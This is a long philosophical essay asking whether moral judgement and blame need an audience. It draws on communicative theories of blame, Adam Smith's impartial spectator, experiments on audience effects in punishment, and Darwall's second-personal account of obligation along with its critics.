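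The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) points out that people often blame each other without saying so. In *Reverse-Engineering Blame*, Sliwa describes blaming as a social practice of accusing people and demanding explanations, but allows that it can be private, when someone merely thinks it. T. M. Scanlon concluded that blame itself isn't communication and only its expression is. Gary Watson, by contrast, called resentment "incipiently communicative" and said that people mean to express it in some sense, though he considered that sense elusive and the encyclopedia says it still is.

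Macnamara argues in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* that resentment a person keeps to herself is still a message. She separates the message from the act of communicating it. A "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it is still in the garage, and so is an unsent email. In her view, a message represents the world in a certain way and has the function of getting a recipient to accept what it represents. Unexpressed resentment has both features, since it represents someone as having done wrong and has the function of getting a recipient to accept this. A wrongdoer accepts it when he feels guilty, because guilt represents him as having done wrong.

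Macnamara counts an effect as a function of a thing if earlier things of that kind had that effect often enough, and if this helps to explain why things of that kind exist now. A function in this sense doesn't depend on what Ruth intends. Pumping blood is a function of hearts because past hearts pumped blood, which kept their owners alive to have children with hearts. She argues that past resentment showed on people's faces and often made wrongdoers feel guilty and make amends, which repaired relationships and held moral communities together. Those communities brought up children to care about moral values, and only people who care about moral values feel resentment. So resentment can have a communicative function even on occasions when it doesn't perform it, just as a coffee maker still has its function when it is in a cupboard.

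This explains how a silent state can be called communicative without paradox. The history is less secure, since Macnamara acknowledges that she has no direct experimental evidence that resentful or indignant faces make wrongdoers feel guilty. She relies instead on studies of other emotions and on everyday experience. Even if the history is right, Ruth's indignation on the bus could be communicative without anyone to receive it, just as fear can be. Macnamara notes that a frightened face makes other people afraid, so fear may well have a communicative function too, but a hiker who meets a snake while alone on a mountain is still afraid. Like the point about sunburn, Macnamara's claim is about where the attitude came from and not about whether anyone is listening now.

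### Helen's diary

A dead wrongdoer can't receive blame. In *Blaming the dead*, Jefferson (2024) takes an example from David Lodge's novel *Thinks…*. After her husband Martin dies, Helen discovers that he was repeatedly unfaithful. She is furious, and writes in her diary that she would divorce him if he were alive. If blame were by definition an attempt to improve the person blamed, Helen couldn't be blaming Martin.

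McKenna avoids this result by treating blame of the dead as derivative, making sense because of how we would respond to them if they were alive. He says he can blame Hitler or Lee Harvey Oswald because he can imagine confronting them, but he can't blame Caesar in this way. Miranda Fricker uses a similar strategy in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), where communicative blame is the paradigm that explains the other kinds, though not all blame has to be communicative.

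Jefferson contrasts Helen with the crowd that pulled down a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in Bristol in June 2020. The crowd was taking a stand in front of living people, so it didn't matter much that Colston couldn't feel ashamed. But Helen wants to tell Martin, and telling anyone else wouldn't be enough. A post on the Blog of the APA (2026) likewise treats a widow's reproach and the removal of honours as communication with different targets. Jefferson thinks that Helen's blame is fitting but can't achieve its communicative purpose, which is why the case is tragic. Macnamara thinks that blame directed at the dead misfires, like a promise made to a donkey, because they can't respond to it, but that it can still be accurate about what they did while alive.

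Accuracy is what matters for moral judgement. Suppose Helen judges that Martin wronged her. She can be right even if she has no one to express her anger to. People can also judge without blaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a criminal who recognises that his partner's crime is wrong but admires him for carrying it out so skilfully. So a communicative theory could be entirely correct about blame without showing that moral judgement needs an audience. To show that, its defenders would have to establish that judging an act wrong already involves addressing someone, as Stephen Darwall thinks unexpressed blame does.

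M and Helen show that a moral judgement doesn't have to be expressed, but perhaps it has to be expressible. This can't mean that someone else alive must be able to understand it. Murdoch remarks that when M calls D "common", we can fully understand her only if we know both D and M. If M outlived everyone else who knew them both, her judgement would still be a moral judgement.

A weaker and more plausible condition is that someone who had known both women could have understood M if she had tried to explain her judgement, even badly, by recalling a few incidents. If that person could never have worked out what M thought of D, or what would have counted against it, it would be hard to say how M's judgement differed from a mood she fell into when she thought about D.

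## How far moral judgement depends on other people's reactions

M revised her opinion of her daughter-in-law without help, but she did it by calling herself snobbish and jealous, faults people usually notice in others first. Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that nobody could begin to examine her own character in this way unless she had lived among other people. AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* reprints the relevant chapters.

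### The mirror

Smith imagines someone who grows up without ever communicating with another human being. Smith writes that this man could no more think about his own character than about the beauty or ugliness of his own face. He would pay attention to the things that please or hurt him, and hardly ever to his feelings about them. He might be overjoyed to find fruit, for example, but never proud or ashamed of being so overjoyed. Society gives him the mirror he lacked, which Smith locates "in the countenance and behaviour of those he lives with". Their reactions show him that they share some of his feelings and are disgusted by others, so he starts to have feelings about his feelings.

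In Smith's account, a child who grows up among other people begins by judging them. She imagines being in someone's situation, and approves of his feelings if she finds she would share them. She then discovers that other people judge her too, and becomes anxious to know whether she deserves their praise or blame. To find out, she tries to look at her own conduct as she would look at a stranger's. Smith describes this as dividing himself into two persons, one who judges and one who is judged. But real onlookers may be ignorant or have something to gain, so she learns to ask how a fair and well-informed onlooker would respond. Smith calls this imagined onlooker the impartial spectator.

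In this account, a child judges others before she thinks about anyone's view of her. Ruth can therefore condemn Daniel without the mirror. She imagines being Daniel and can't share his amusement, but when she imagines being the waiter, she shares his humiliation. The mirror explains how she could have come to condemn herself if she had laughed along.

Even there, the dependence is causal, and nobody can ethically test it by raising a child in isolation. Perhaps a lifelong Crusoe who smashed his fish trap in a rage and went hungry would start to watch his temper. Smith could reply that Crusoe has learned only that his temper can leave him hungry, and doesn't yet find anything ugly about it.

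Smith also makes a constitutive claim, that any judgement we form about our own conduct must bear "some secret reference" to the judgement of others, either as it is, as it would be under a certain condition, or as we imagine it ought to be. The first involves an actual audience and the second a possible one. The third is much less demanding, because a man who thinks everyone in his town is wrong about him, and always will be, is still thinking about how they ought to judge him. If that is enough, Smith's claim is easy to accept, but we then need an explanation of "ought" that the townspeople's reactions can't provide.

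### Praise and praiseworthiness

In the next chapter of the AdamSmithWorks text, Smith separates the desire for praise from the desire to be praiseworthy, that is, to deserve praise whether or not anyone gives it. The two desires can diverge. Only a vain person enjoys applause for something he didn't do. And some criminals whom nobody suspected have confessed to terrible crimes, which would make no sense if they dreaded only blame. Smith compares moral judgement to a legal system with a right of appeal. Real spectators, "the man without", give the first verdict, but a person can appeal to "the man within", his own conscience.

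Conscience doesn't always outweigh other people's opinions of us. Smith says that when everyone around us condemns us loudly, conscience, which he calls "the man within", defends us "with fear and hesitation". He thought other people's opinions matter to us in proportion to our uncertainty about our own. He knew two mathematicians who never seemed bothered when the public neglected their work, since they could prove they were right. Racine, who couldn't prove *Phèdre* was a good play, resolved to stop writing for the stage after its poor reception. Moral judgements seem more like Racine's opinion of his play than like mathematical results, so on Smith's view we should expect audiences to influence them, especially in hard cases.

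According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy*, the impartial spectator starts as a product of society, but a person who has internalised it can use it to criticise her society. This works well when the neighbours are ignorant or biased. Suppose everyone in Ruth's town laughs at people who stammer. A well-informed spectator would know how the waiter feels, and an impartial one would have no wish to stay on good terms with Daniel. But if growing up there has also dulled people's sympathy, someone from the town might imagine a spectator who was well informed, impartial and still amused. Ruth would then need another way to correct the spectator's feelings, and she couldn't find it by consulting her neighbours.

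David Hume, Smith's friend, had a similar idea. He thought that feelings spread from person to person, like a vibration passing between strings, and that we therefore feel most for the people nearest to us. We correct for this by taking up what he called a "steady and general point of view". He thought we do so partly because people who each judged from their own position would constantly contradict one another and could hardly hold a conversation. So for Hume, the need to talk to others helps explain why we judge from a common standpoint, although someone who has learned to do it can do it alone. Smith thinks the correction starts earlier because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he believes our feelings already include a wish to bring them into line with other people's.

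### Paying to punish

If people cared only about praise, they would stop punishing wrongdoers when nobody could see them do it. *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) tested this with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the main experiment, two students had played a game in which both could have won $25. One cooperated and the other defected, so the defector won $30 and the cooperator got nothing. The experimenters then gave $10 each to 87 other students, who could keep it all or spend some of it to reduce the defector's winnings. Each dollar they spent took $3 from the defector.

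| Who would know the amount | Students who paid | Average spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 13 of 31 | $1.06 |
| The experimenter | 17 of 26 | $2.54 |
| Everyone in the room | 20 of 30 | $3.17 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. An audience of just the experimenter made almost as much difference as a whole room, and the gap between those two groups wasn't significant. A smaller experiment with a different game gave a weaker result, with 38% of the students paying when they were anonymous and 47% when the experimenter would know.

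So audiences matter, but more than a third of the anonymous students in each experiment gave up money to punish a stranger who had done nothing to them. One wrote that they had no reason not to take as much money as possible, but "figured I should start deducting at least a little".

Later work suggests that the effect of an audience is often smaller. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (2023) reports a study of about 2,400 Americans in which making punishment observable raised the share who punished from 19% to 23% among Democrats and from 22% to 27% among Republicans. Neither increase quite reached statistical significance. Audiences can also discourage punishment. *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation* describes an experiment by Rockenbach and Milinski in which people paid to hide that they had punished someone, presumably because punishing can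 make a person look spiteful.

The audience for a moral judgement also includes the wrongdoer. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports experiments in which third parties could punish a player either openly or without the player finding out. They punished more when the player would find out, but even hidden punishment fell more often on players who had been unfair. That is hard to explain if people punish only to send the wrongdoer a message.

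It is unclear how much people punish strangers outside these games. *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) argues that the games' design may inflate the figures. In *No Evidence for Moral Reward and Punishment in an Anonymous Context* (2016), Clavien, Mersch and Chapuisat told people about the past conduct of candidates in a real violin competition and asked them to vote anonymously. The voters didn't punish a candidate who had behaved immorally, but they may have condemned the behaviour and still thought that the best player should win.

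All of these experiments share the problem that how much people punish may not reflect how harshly they judge. A student who kept the whole $10 may have thought just as badly of the defector as one who spent it on punishment.

### Outrage when nobody is watching

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, came closer to measuring judgement itself. They suspected that people care about their reputations even when those aren't at stake. In their example, you miss an office collection for the homeless because you are in a meeting, and later see a stranger insult a homeless man in the street. Nobody from work is there, but you may get angrier at the stranger than if you had been at the collection, because you have had no chance to show your colleagues that you are generous.

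Seven online experiments with 8,440 participants tested this. Each participant considered a player who had 30 cents and refused to share it with someone who had none, then rated their own outrage from 0 to 100. Half of the participants also had a chance to share money themselves, with somebody else. Sharing is a better sign of trustworthiness than condemning selfish people, so those who could share had less to gain from condemnation. Everyone was anonymous and would never meet the others. Average outrage was 35.2 among people who couldn't share and 30.2 among those who could. In four further comparisons totalling 6,076 people, 32% of those who couldn't share paid to punish, compared with 27% of those who could.

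Guilt is an alternative explanation, since someone who has just kept her own 30 cents may hesitate to condemn another person for doing the same. To check this, Jordan and Rand invited one experiment's participants back about two weeks later and gave all of them the chance to share. Even among people who shared in the follow-up, having had a chance to share in the original experiment was linked to less anger, although the effect was stronger among those who didn't share in the follow-up.

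The shift in outrage is about a sixth of a standard deviation, so detecting it reliably took thousands of participants. In most of the experiments, the score was an average of three ratings: how angry the participant felt, how much the player deserved punishment and how morally bad the player was. The average could change mostly because of anger, with little change in the moral verdict. Jordan and Rand also accept that participants may have felt the same outrage and only been keener to express it. The audience that mattered may also have been the participants themselves, since they reported more concern with seeing themselves as good people than with how others or the experimenters saw them.

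### Public and private verdicts

People also know how their moral verdicts make them look. Someone who refuses to harm one person to save several tends to seem warm, while someone who accepts the harm tends to seem cold but competent. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) investigates whether people use this knowledge, and *Impression Formation and Impression Management* (Rom, 2017) gives the details. In the most relevant study, 200 Americans imagined an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. Half learned that the foundation offering it wanted skilled and ambitious thinkers, and half that it wanted good-natured, helpful listeners. All then considered a dilemma in which causing harm would lead to the best overall outcome. They rated how appropriate the harm was on a seven-point scale, once as they would answer in front of the interviewers and once as they would privately.

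The public answers averaged 5.40 when the foundation wanted thinkers and 4.37 when it wanted listeners, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. The private answers were almost the same, at 5.16 and 5.28. Taken at face value, this means that people adjust what they tell an audience without changing their actual judgement, but the participants only imagined the interview. They also gave their public and private answers in the same questionnaire, which invites people to show that their principles don't change with the audience. In an earlier study, 120 German students who didn't get separate public and private questions accepted harm more readily when they thought the test measured logical reasoning (4.74) than when they thought it measured emotional competence (4.06). Either they were trying to look good or the instructions changed how they thought about the dilemma.

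Group pressure can also change what people say is right. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (2024) describes a study by Kundu and Cummins in which people judged dilemmas either privately or alongside actors whom the experimenters had told what to answer. With the actors present, people's answers moved towards the actors'. In another study the paper surveys, people conformed less about moral norms than about social conventions and decency. Some who conformed may have been hiding their real opinions. Others may have reasoned that if everyone else disagreed, they had probably missed something. That is a sensible response to a hard case, and it fits Smith's remark about uncertainty.

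Another group of experiments tested whether a picture of eyes would affect people as an audience does. At first it seemed to. However, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, combined the available studies in two meta-analyses and found no evidence that such pictures make people more generous. One covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to the British Psychological Society. The same team studied moral judgements in *Effect of artificial surveillance cues on reported moral judgment* (2017). Their own four experiments found no effect. Of their two meta-analyses, each covering six experiments, one found no significant effect and the other's result was on the edge of significance.

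Newer studies mostly agree. *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (2026) found no reliable effect on whether people made fair choices in online bargaining. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021), which had 355 participants, people gave no more even in a public condition, although they did feel observed. However, *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior* (2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes cut antisocial behaviour by 35%. Perhaps eyes deter people from doing wrong without making them kinder. Neither finding gives much reason to think that a picture of eyes would have changed Ruth's opinion of Daniel.

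### What moral judgement evolved to do

If audiences affect condemnation, its original function may explain why. Two of the Pennsylvania experimenters later developed a theory that moral judgement evolved to help bystanders choose sides in disputes. Suppose two people in a small group are fighting and everyone else has to back one of them. If the bystanders always back the stronger fighter, they end up on the same side, but he can then exploit everybody. If they back their own friends, no one becomes a tyrant, but the group splits and the fight gets bigger. The solution, on this theory, is for everyone to side against whoever did wrong. The bystanders can all see what the fighters did, so they can all pick the same side, and no individual wins every time.

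This theory explains why people judge quarrels that don't involve them and why they sometimes side against a friend. It also makes moral judgement depend on other people, since a rule for choosing sides is useful only if others follow it. The theory has more trouble explaining why so many moral rules protect people from harm, because almost any shared rule, such as one against wearing green, would coordinate bystanders just as well.

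The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), starts instead from cooperation. Like Pettit, he imagines early humans who had to hunt and forage together or go hungry. Partners made joint commitments that gave each a part to play, and each could protest if the other failed to play it. Because the standard for a part was the same whoever played it, people could apply it to themselves and feel guilty when they fell short. Later, as groups grew, people came to treat the group's norms as binding on every member. This account better explains why morality is so often about fairness and harm, and why people judge themselves. It is less clear how it explains anger at a stranger who cheats another stranger.

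Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello found in 2012 that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching than when they were alone, whereas chimpanzees behaved the same either way. This suggests that concern for reputation begins early in humans and may be missing in our closest relatives. The finding doesn't help decide between the two theories, because a good reputation would help both in finding a hunting partner and in gaining allies for a fight. The study also measured how children behave rather than what they think is right.

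### From what it is for to what it is

Even if one of these theories is true, it doesn't follow that a moral judgement needs an audience. Primates may have evolved to see red because it helped them find ripe fruit, but people can see the red of a bus just as well. Similarly, Ruth may have inherited her ability to make moral judgements from ancestors who needed to know whom to back in a fight, but she can use it to judge Daniel when there is no fight and nobody to join.

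The anonymous experiments are harder to interpret. Thirteen students put money in a sealed envelope to punish a defector, which may mean that they would have condemned him whoever was watching. Jordan and Rand offer another explanation. Other people usually find out what we do, and checking for exceptions takes effort, so people may behave as if their reputation were always at stake. Krasnow (2016) discusses a different theory, that people punish strangers' wrongdoing to deter others from mistreating the punishers themselves, but makes a similar point. A psychological mechanism can work well on average in the conditions that shaped it and still produce behaviour that looks pointless in an unusual setting, such as a laboratory with an opaque bin for anonymous envelopes.

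The habit explanation is too easy on its own because it can account for any amount of anonymous condemnation. Jordan and Rand improved on it by making a prediction that could have failed. They predicted that anonymous outrage would fall when people had a better way to look good, and it fell by five points out of 35. The experiments don't show whether the other 30 points are also habit or are what people feel about selfishness when they aren't thinking about their reputations.

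Even if habit explained all 35 points, it would explain only why people judge as harshly as they do, not what they are doing when they judge. If you had shouted at the stranger who insulted the homeless man, and a psychologist convinced you that you were so angry partly because you had missed the collection at work, you would probably wonder whether you had been too hard on the stranger. If condemning him were only a way to look good, you would have no reason to wonder, since you had more to gain from condemning him that day than on most others. You wonder because you were trying to judge him correctly, and the collection had nothing to do with what he did. Smith similarly points out that a man who bribes all the judges in his lawsuit can win the case that way but can't find out whether he was in the right.

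## Whether calling an act wrong makes a demand on someone

Ruth can try to judge Daniel fairly when nobody is watching her. But several philosophers think that if she concludes his act was wrong, and not just cruel, her conclusion already involves other people. In their view, an act is wrong only if somebody is entitled to demand that we not do it.

John Stuart Mill (1863) came close to this view in *Utilitarianism*. He claimed that we call an act wrong only if we mean to imply that the person who did it ought to be punished, whether by law, by public opinion or, failing those, by their own conscience. Mill thought that we may exact a duty from someone "as one exacts a debt". We may have good reasons not to, such as the harm it would do to others, but the person would have no right to complain if we did. He distinguished duties from other things that we would like people to do, and may even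 despise them for not doing, while admitting that they have no duty to do them.

"Punishment" is an odd word for a pang of conscience or a cold look from a friend. P. F. Strawson gave a fuller account of such responses in his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He pointed out that someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Strawson thought that we demand a degree of goodwill from the people we deal with, and that we resent them when they show us ill will or indifference instead. The other responses he called reactive attitudes include indignation on someone else's behalf and guilt about one's own conduct, as the Open University's notes on the lecture explain.

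We sometimes give up these attitudes. If Daniel had been delirious with fever, his friends would have thought about how to get him home instead of what he owed the waiter. Strawson called this the objective attitude. When we resent someone, by contrast, we treat him as a person who could have met the demand. Strawson also held that making the demand is just being prone to such attitudes. In that sense, the waiter demands respect from Daniel even if he says nothing.

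### The person standing on your foot

Stephen Darwall built a theory of moral obligation on these ideas. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), he asks you to imagine that someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him see that you are in pain. Pain is bad, so he has a reason to end it, as does anyone else who could move his foot. You may not even need to speak, since a whimper might be enough.

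If a man is standing on your foot, you might demand that he get off because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. He can accept this reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand and that you may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one whose validity depends on one person's authority to make a demand of another.

The badness of pain and the authority of the demand can give someone reasons for opposite acts. In *Moral Obligation*, Schaab (2022) supposes that Arnold is standing on Bella's foot and could somehow reduce the total amount of foot-trampling in the world by staying there. If only the amount of pain mattered, he should stay. Bella's demand would still require him to get off, because it concerns what he is doing to her.

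Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, suspects that a demand like Bella's creates no new reason. Perhaps she is only drawing Arnold's attention to an ordinary one, that people shouldn't cause each other undue harm. Darwall answers by imagining a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet and treats the rule against it as more important than anything else, but who denies that he answers to anyone for keeping it, even to God. If this man stepped on Bella's foot, he would think he had made a terrible mistake, much as a careful logician would if she contradicted herself, but he wouldn't think Bella had any right to complain. Darwall concludes that the man can't believe he has a moral obligation to keep off people's feet, however strictly he does so.

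It is hard to believe that the man means by "wrong" what the rest of us mean, because he couldn't consistently feel wronged if someone stepped on his foot on purpose. This counts against a critic who says that he does think stepping on feet is wrong and merely has a strange view about who may complain.

### Recommended and required

Darwall (2017) states in *What Are Moral Reasons?* that, necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it is the kind of act it would be blameworthy to do without an adequate excuse. Because an excuse can remove blame, an act can be wrong without being blameworthy. For example, someone who screams at a child after three nights without sleep may have treated the child wrongly and still have an excuse.

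Darwall also argues that nobody can define obligation by adding up moral reasons. Suppose that you could do the most good by giving most of your savings to a hospital. An act consequentialist, who thinks it is always wrong to do less than the most good, says that you must. A follower of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler agrees that morality recommends the gift above any other use of the money, but thinks that you may keep it because giving it up would be such a large sacrifice. Since neither of them is confused, "required" can't mean "most recommended". Darwall traces the distinction to Francisco Suárez, who separated law from counsel in the early seventeenth century.

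This establishes that obligation adds something to moral reasons, but not what it adds. Darwall considers two other candidates and finds that neither is unique to morality, since the rules of etiquette also apply to us whatever we want, and the requirements of logic also override other considerations. Lerm replies that morality might be special because it does both. Etiquette gives way when you can save a life by jumping a queue, and what logic requires you to believe depends on what you already believe. Lukas Naegeli makes a related case in an article summarised in the University of Passau's *Neuerscheinung zur deliberativen Signifikanz moralischer Pflichten*. He argues that obligations seem to rule some options out from the start, and that philosophers who trace obligations back to ordinary reasons can either explain this or dismiss it as an illusion.

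The dispute about the savings gives Darwall a better argument. Suppose Scheffler's follower conceded that you would have no excuse for keeping the money, that other people could fairly reproach you for it and that you ought to feel guilty. It is hard to see what he could still mean by adding that keeping it would not be wrong.

Darwall then has to get from blame to demands. By "blame" he doesn't mean just any fault-finding. A chess teacher finds fault with a pupil's opening without expecting her to feel guilty. Blame in Darwall's sense is one of Strawson's reactive attitudes, and in blaming a wrongdoer we implicitly demand that he take responsibility for what he did. These attitudes come with "an implicit RSVP", in a phrase of Darwall's that Schaab quotes. In outline, the argument is this:

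1. To judge an act wrong is to judge that it would be blameworthy without an excuse.
2. To blame someone is to address a demand to him, at least implicitly.
3. Blame is therefore warranted only if somebody has the authority to make that demand.
4. So to judge an act wrong is to judge that somebody has the authority to demand that people not do it.

It is debatable whether blame that stays in a diary or on a bus addresses anyone, but the conclusion doesn't require Ruth to blame Daniel. If she judges without blaming, her judgement implies that someone may make a demand on him, but it doesn't make that demand itself.

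### Conscience and the second person within

Mill allowed that a wrongdoer's only punishment might be a guilty conscience, and Lerm thinks this undermines Darwall's conclusion. Suppose you break a promise to Sally and nobody ever finds out. Lerm argues that Sally can't have the authority to hold you accountable for something she doesn't know about, so you are accountable only to yourself. Some obligations would then have nothing to do with anyone else's authority. Darwall couldn't solve this by replying that a secret breach is merely a personal failing, like skipping the gym, because somebody hearing about an act can't make it immoral.

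Lerm is right about that, but the same point counts against the claim about Sally. A landlord who doesn't notice that you underpaid the rent still has a right to the money, and lacks only an occasion to ask for it. Sally is in the same position. When you feel guilty in secret, you make the complaint against yourself that she could have made.

Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, gives conscience a larger role. When you notice that you are tempted to do something, you can ask whether you should, and if the answer is no, you command yourself not to. Korsgaard thinks that the human mind therefore has authority over itself, and that each of us has "a second-personal voice within". She concedes that this account is incomplete. It explains how Daniel could owe it to himself to treat the waiter decently, but not how he could owe it to the waiter. The difference matters for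 forgiveness. Darwall says that a person who has been wronged has a special standing to demand compensation, to waive it or to forgive. If Daniel had wronged only himself, he could settle the matter by forgiving himself.

Conscience still has a part in Darwall's theory, because a demand differs from a threat. If Daniel stops because he fears the waiter will spit in his soup, he is responding to a threat. To respond to a demand, he has to see that it is justified, and so be able to make it of himself. Korsgaard notes that Darwall twice quotes Kant's remark that I can recognise an obligation to others only in so far as I also put myself under obligation. Because responding to a demand requires this ability, nobody can sensibly blame a thunderstorm, and it is a real question whether an AI system could make or respond to demands.

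Korsgaard also asks why anyone has to make demands at all. Darwall points out that people find it hard to stop, and that even Stalin felt resentment, but he admits that this doesn't settle the philosophical question. He would say that someone who never felt resentment or guilt was failing to see reasons that she had anyway, though she could still see that Daniel was cruel.

Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, doubts that Darwall has found a distinctive way of reasoning. In an example of Kant's, a prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man can work out by himself that he ought to refuse. Pauer-Studer thinks that Darwall assumes this answer when he adds that others could hold the man responsible, and that moral thinking can't consist of real arguments with other people about their claims. This is a good objection to the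 idea that we discover our obligations by exchanging demands. But Darwall could still be right about what an obligation is, because a person can work out alone who is entitled to demand something, as an heir can by reading a will.

### Who speaks for the moral community

Bella can object to Arnold because it is her foot. Daniel didn't mock Ruth, so it is less obvious what authority she has to object. Darwall says that people can also make demands as representatives of the moral community, whose members hold one another to certain standards. The community takes over a role that once belonged to God. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that talk of moral obligation treats morality as a kind of law, and that people who no longer believe in a divine lawgiver should give up such talk.

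But the moral community has no meetings or spokesman through which to make demands, and Lerm quotes Douglas Lavin, who asked whether it makes sense to think of it as making them. If the community consists of the people actually around, they may demand the wrong things. In a town where everybody laughs at people who stammer, nobody demands that Daniel stop. If it is an ideal community whose members always demand what they should, then "the moral community demands it" seems to mean only that the act is obligatory.

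Darwall needs to claim only that each person, simply as a person, has the authority to object when someone mistreats another, not that they speak for a collective. Anybody in a shop, for example, can shout "Stop, thief!" without consulting the other customers. If Darwall's claim is right, Ruth has the authority to object even if everyone else in her town would laugh.

Ruth still needs some way to tell which objections are justified, and Darwall's definitions don't give her one. He accepts that authority, valid demands, accountability and second-personal reasons form a circle, and that nobody can derive any of them from ideas outside it. So Ruth can use the definitions to understand what she would be claiming if she said that Daniel did wrong, but not to find out whether he did.

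### Claims that nobody makes

R. Jay Wallace thinks Darwall has the explanation backwards, and that our authority to complain comes from the claims we have against other people. In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), he models these claims on promises. If you promise to phone a friend, you have an obligation to her and she has a claim against you. According to the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), Wallace thinks similar obligations and claims connect us with anyone whose interests our actions might affect, whether or not we have agreed to anything.

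Schaab explains the objection to Darwall that people have an obligation not to enslave others whether or not anyone demands that they stop. If somebody does demand it, the demand is justified because slavery was already wrong. Likewise, Daniel wrongs the waiter even if the waiter is too worn down to expect any better.

Schaab answers that Darwall makes obligations depend on what people can legitimately demand, not on what they happen to demand, and that the standards of legitimacy belong to the practice of making demands on one another. He also objects to Wallace's view. If a claim is just a fact about how two people are related, like the fact that one is smarter than the other, then a person who ignores it has got something wrong about the world. That would entitle Bella to correct Arnold, but not to blame him. Wallace explains blame by saying that people naturally take a special interest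 in whether others respect their claims, but Schaab doesn't think this is enough.

Wallace and Darwall differ in how they account for what we owe to those who can't demand anything. Wallace allows that we can owe things to beings who are incapable of such attitudes, so he can say directly that a neglected baby has a claim. Darwall has to rely on other people to make the demand for her. But Darwall can easily accept Mill's point that we have a duty to be charitable although no particular person has a right to our charity, because anyone may reproach a miser. Wallace has to find somebody whose claim the miser ignored. Neither Wallace nor Darwall thinks that the waiter must actually have objected to Daniel, or that anyone must have heard Ruth's verdict.

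### The last human being

The philosopher Richard Routley described a harder case in 1973, in which the last human alive sets about destroying every animal and plant he can reach, perhaps painlessly. Routley used the example to challenge the principle that people may do as they please as long as they don't harm others or seriously harm themselves. Many people agree with him that the man does wrong, even though no one is left to demand that he stop.

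Darwall could reply that the man himself is still there to make the demand. He belongs to the moral community, he grew up making demands on people, and he can make this one on himself. Or Darwall could say that anyone else who were there would be entitled to object, and that a demand can be legitimate without anyone making it. On either reply, an act can be wrong when no other person exists. The trees don't have to demand anything either. Korsgaard observes that we can have duties to care for the environment or for works of art without owing that care to them. The case is harder for Wallace. He might say that the animals have claims against the man, but if the man destroys only the last forest, it is hard to name anyone he has wronged.

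A defender of Darwall could instead deny that the man violates an obligation. Burning the forest would still be a terrible waste, and we could despise the sort of person who would do it. This reply has some plausibility, because some people who condemn the man may be thinking of his destructiveness rather than any duty. But someone who thinks carefully and still concludes that he *must not* burn the forest doesn't seem to be misusing the words. It is better to say that the man can make the demand on himself.

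That answer raises the question of whether people can have duties to themselves. Lerm imagines a man without children or friends who eats so much junk food that he risks heart disease. In Lerm's view, the man does himself a moral wrong, but nobody else has any authority over it. The person at the till can't tell him off, and his doctor can only advise him. Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that such duties make no sense. If I owe you a duty, you can release me from it, so if I owed one to myself, I could release myself whenever it became inconvenient.

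Darwall could call the man foolish without saying he does wrong. He holds that people have reasons to look after themselves whatever they currently want, but he doubts that these are moral reasons. That seems right about the junk food, but less convincing about someone who grovels to everyone he meets because he thinks he deserves no better. If his grovelling is wrong, a friend can tell him to show some self-respect and mean it as more than advice. The duty would then concern how he treats himself, but he would also answer to other people for it, and he couldn't cancel it when it became inconvenient.

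### Demands without shared norms

Chad Van Schoelandt argues in "Moral Accountability and Social Norms" (2018) that accountability also requires people to live under the same social rules. He says resentment is fitting only when we can reasonably expect the other person to recognise our demand as justified. People disagree too much about morality for us to expect this of moral demands in general, but shared social norms can make the expectation reasonable. If a colleague pushes in front of you at the canteen, you can resent it, because you both know how queues work. If someone pushed in front of you in a country where nobody queues, you might be annoyed, but you would have no reason to think they were ignoring a rule they accepted.

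Combined with Darwall's thesis, this could have the alarming result that slavery isn't wrong in a society with no norm against it, because resentment of slave-owners there would be unfitting and so they wouldn't be blameworthy. A defender of both views could avoid this result by treating the missing norm as an excuse. Darwall defines a wrong act as one that would be blameworthy without an excuse, so slavery would still be wrong even if the owners deserved less blame for it.

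But even the claim that resenting them would be unfitting is hard to accept. Enslaved people had every reason to resent their owners, including the owners who would never understand why. Van Schoelandt is more persuasive about what makes accountability work as a practice. Someone who can't see any justification for a demand will probably take it for bullying and is unlikely to apologise.

### Nobody's business

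Even if Darwall is right about obligation, much of moral judgement isn't about obligation. Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) describes someone who betrays her own ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier one that might have enriched her life. We may think she was cowardly and that the choice reflects on her. But we needn't think she is accountable to anyone for it, and we may well feel it is nobody's business. Watson separates appraising people's character in this way from holding them accountable, which involves demands and the possibility of sanctions.

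Most of what Murdoch's M thought about her daughter-in-law, D, was appraisal in Watson's sense. When M stopped finding D vulgar and began to find her refreshingly simple, she wasn't withdrawing a demand. Ruth's judgement that Daniel was cruel is also an appraisal, although what he did certainly concerned the waiter. Ruth could have made that judgement even if, like the man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet, she had thought that nobody is ever accountable to anyone.

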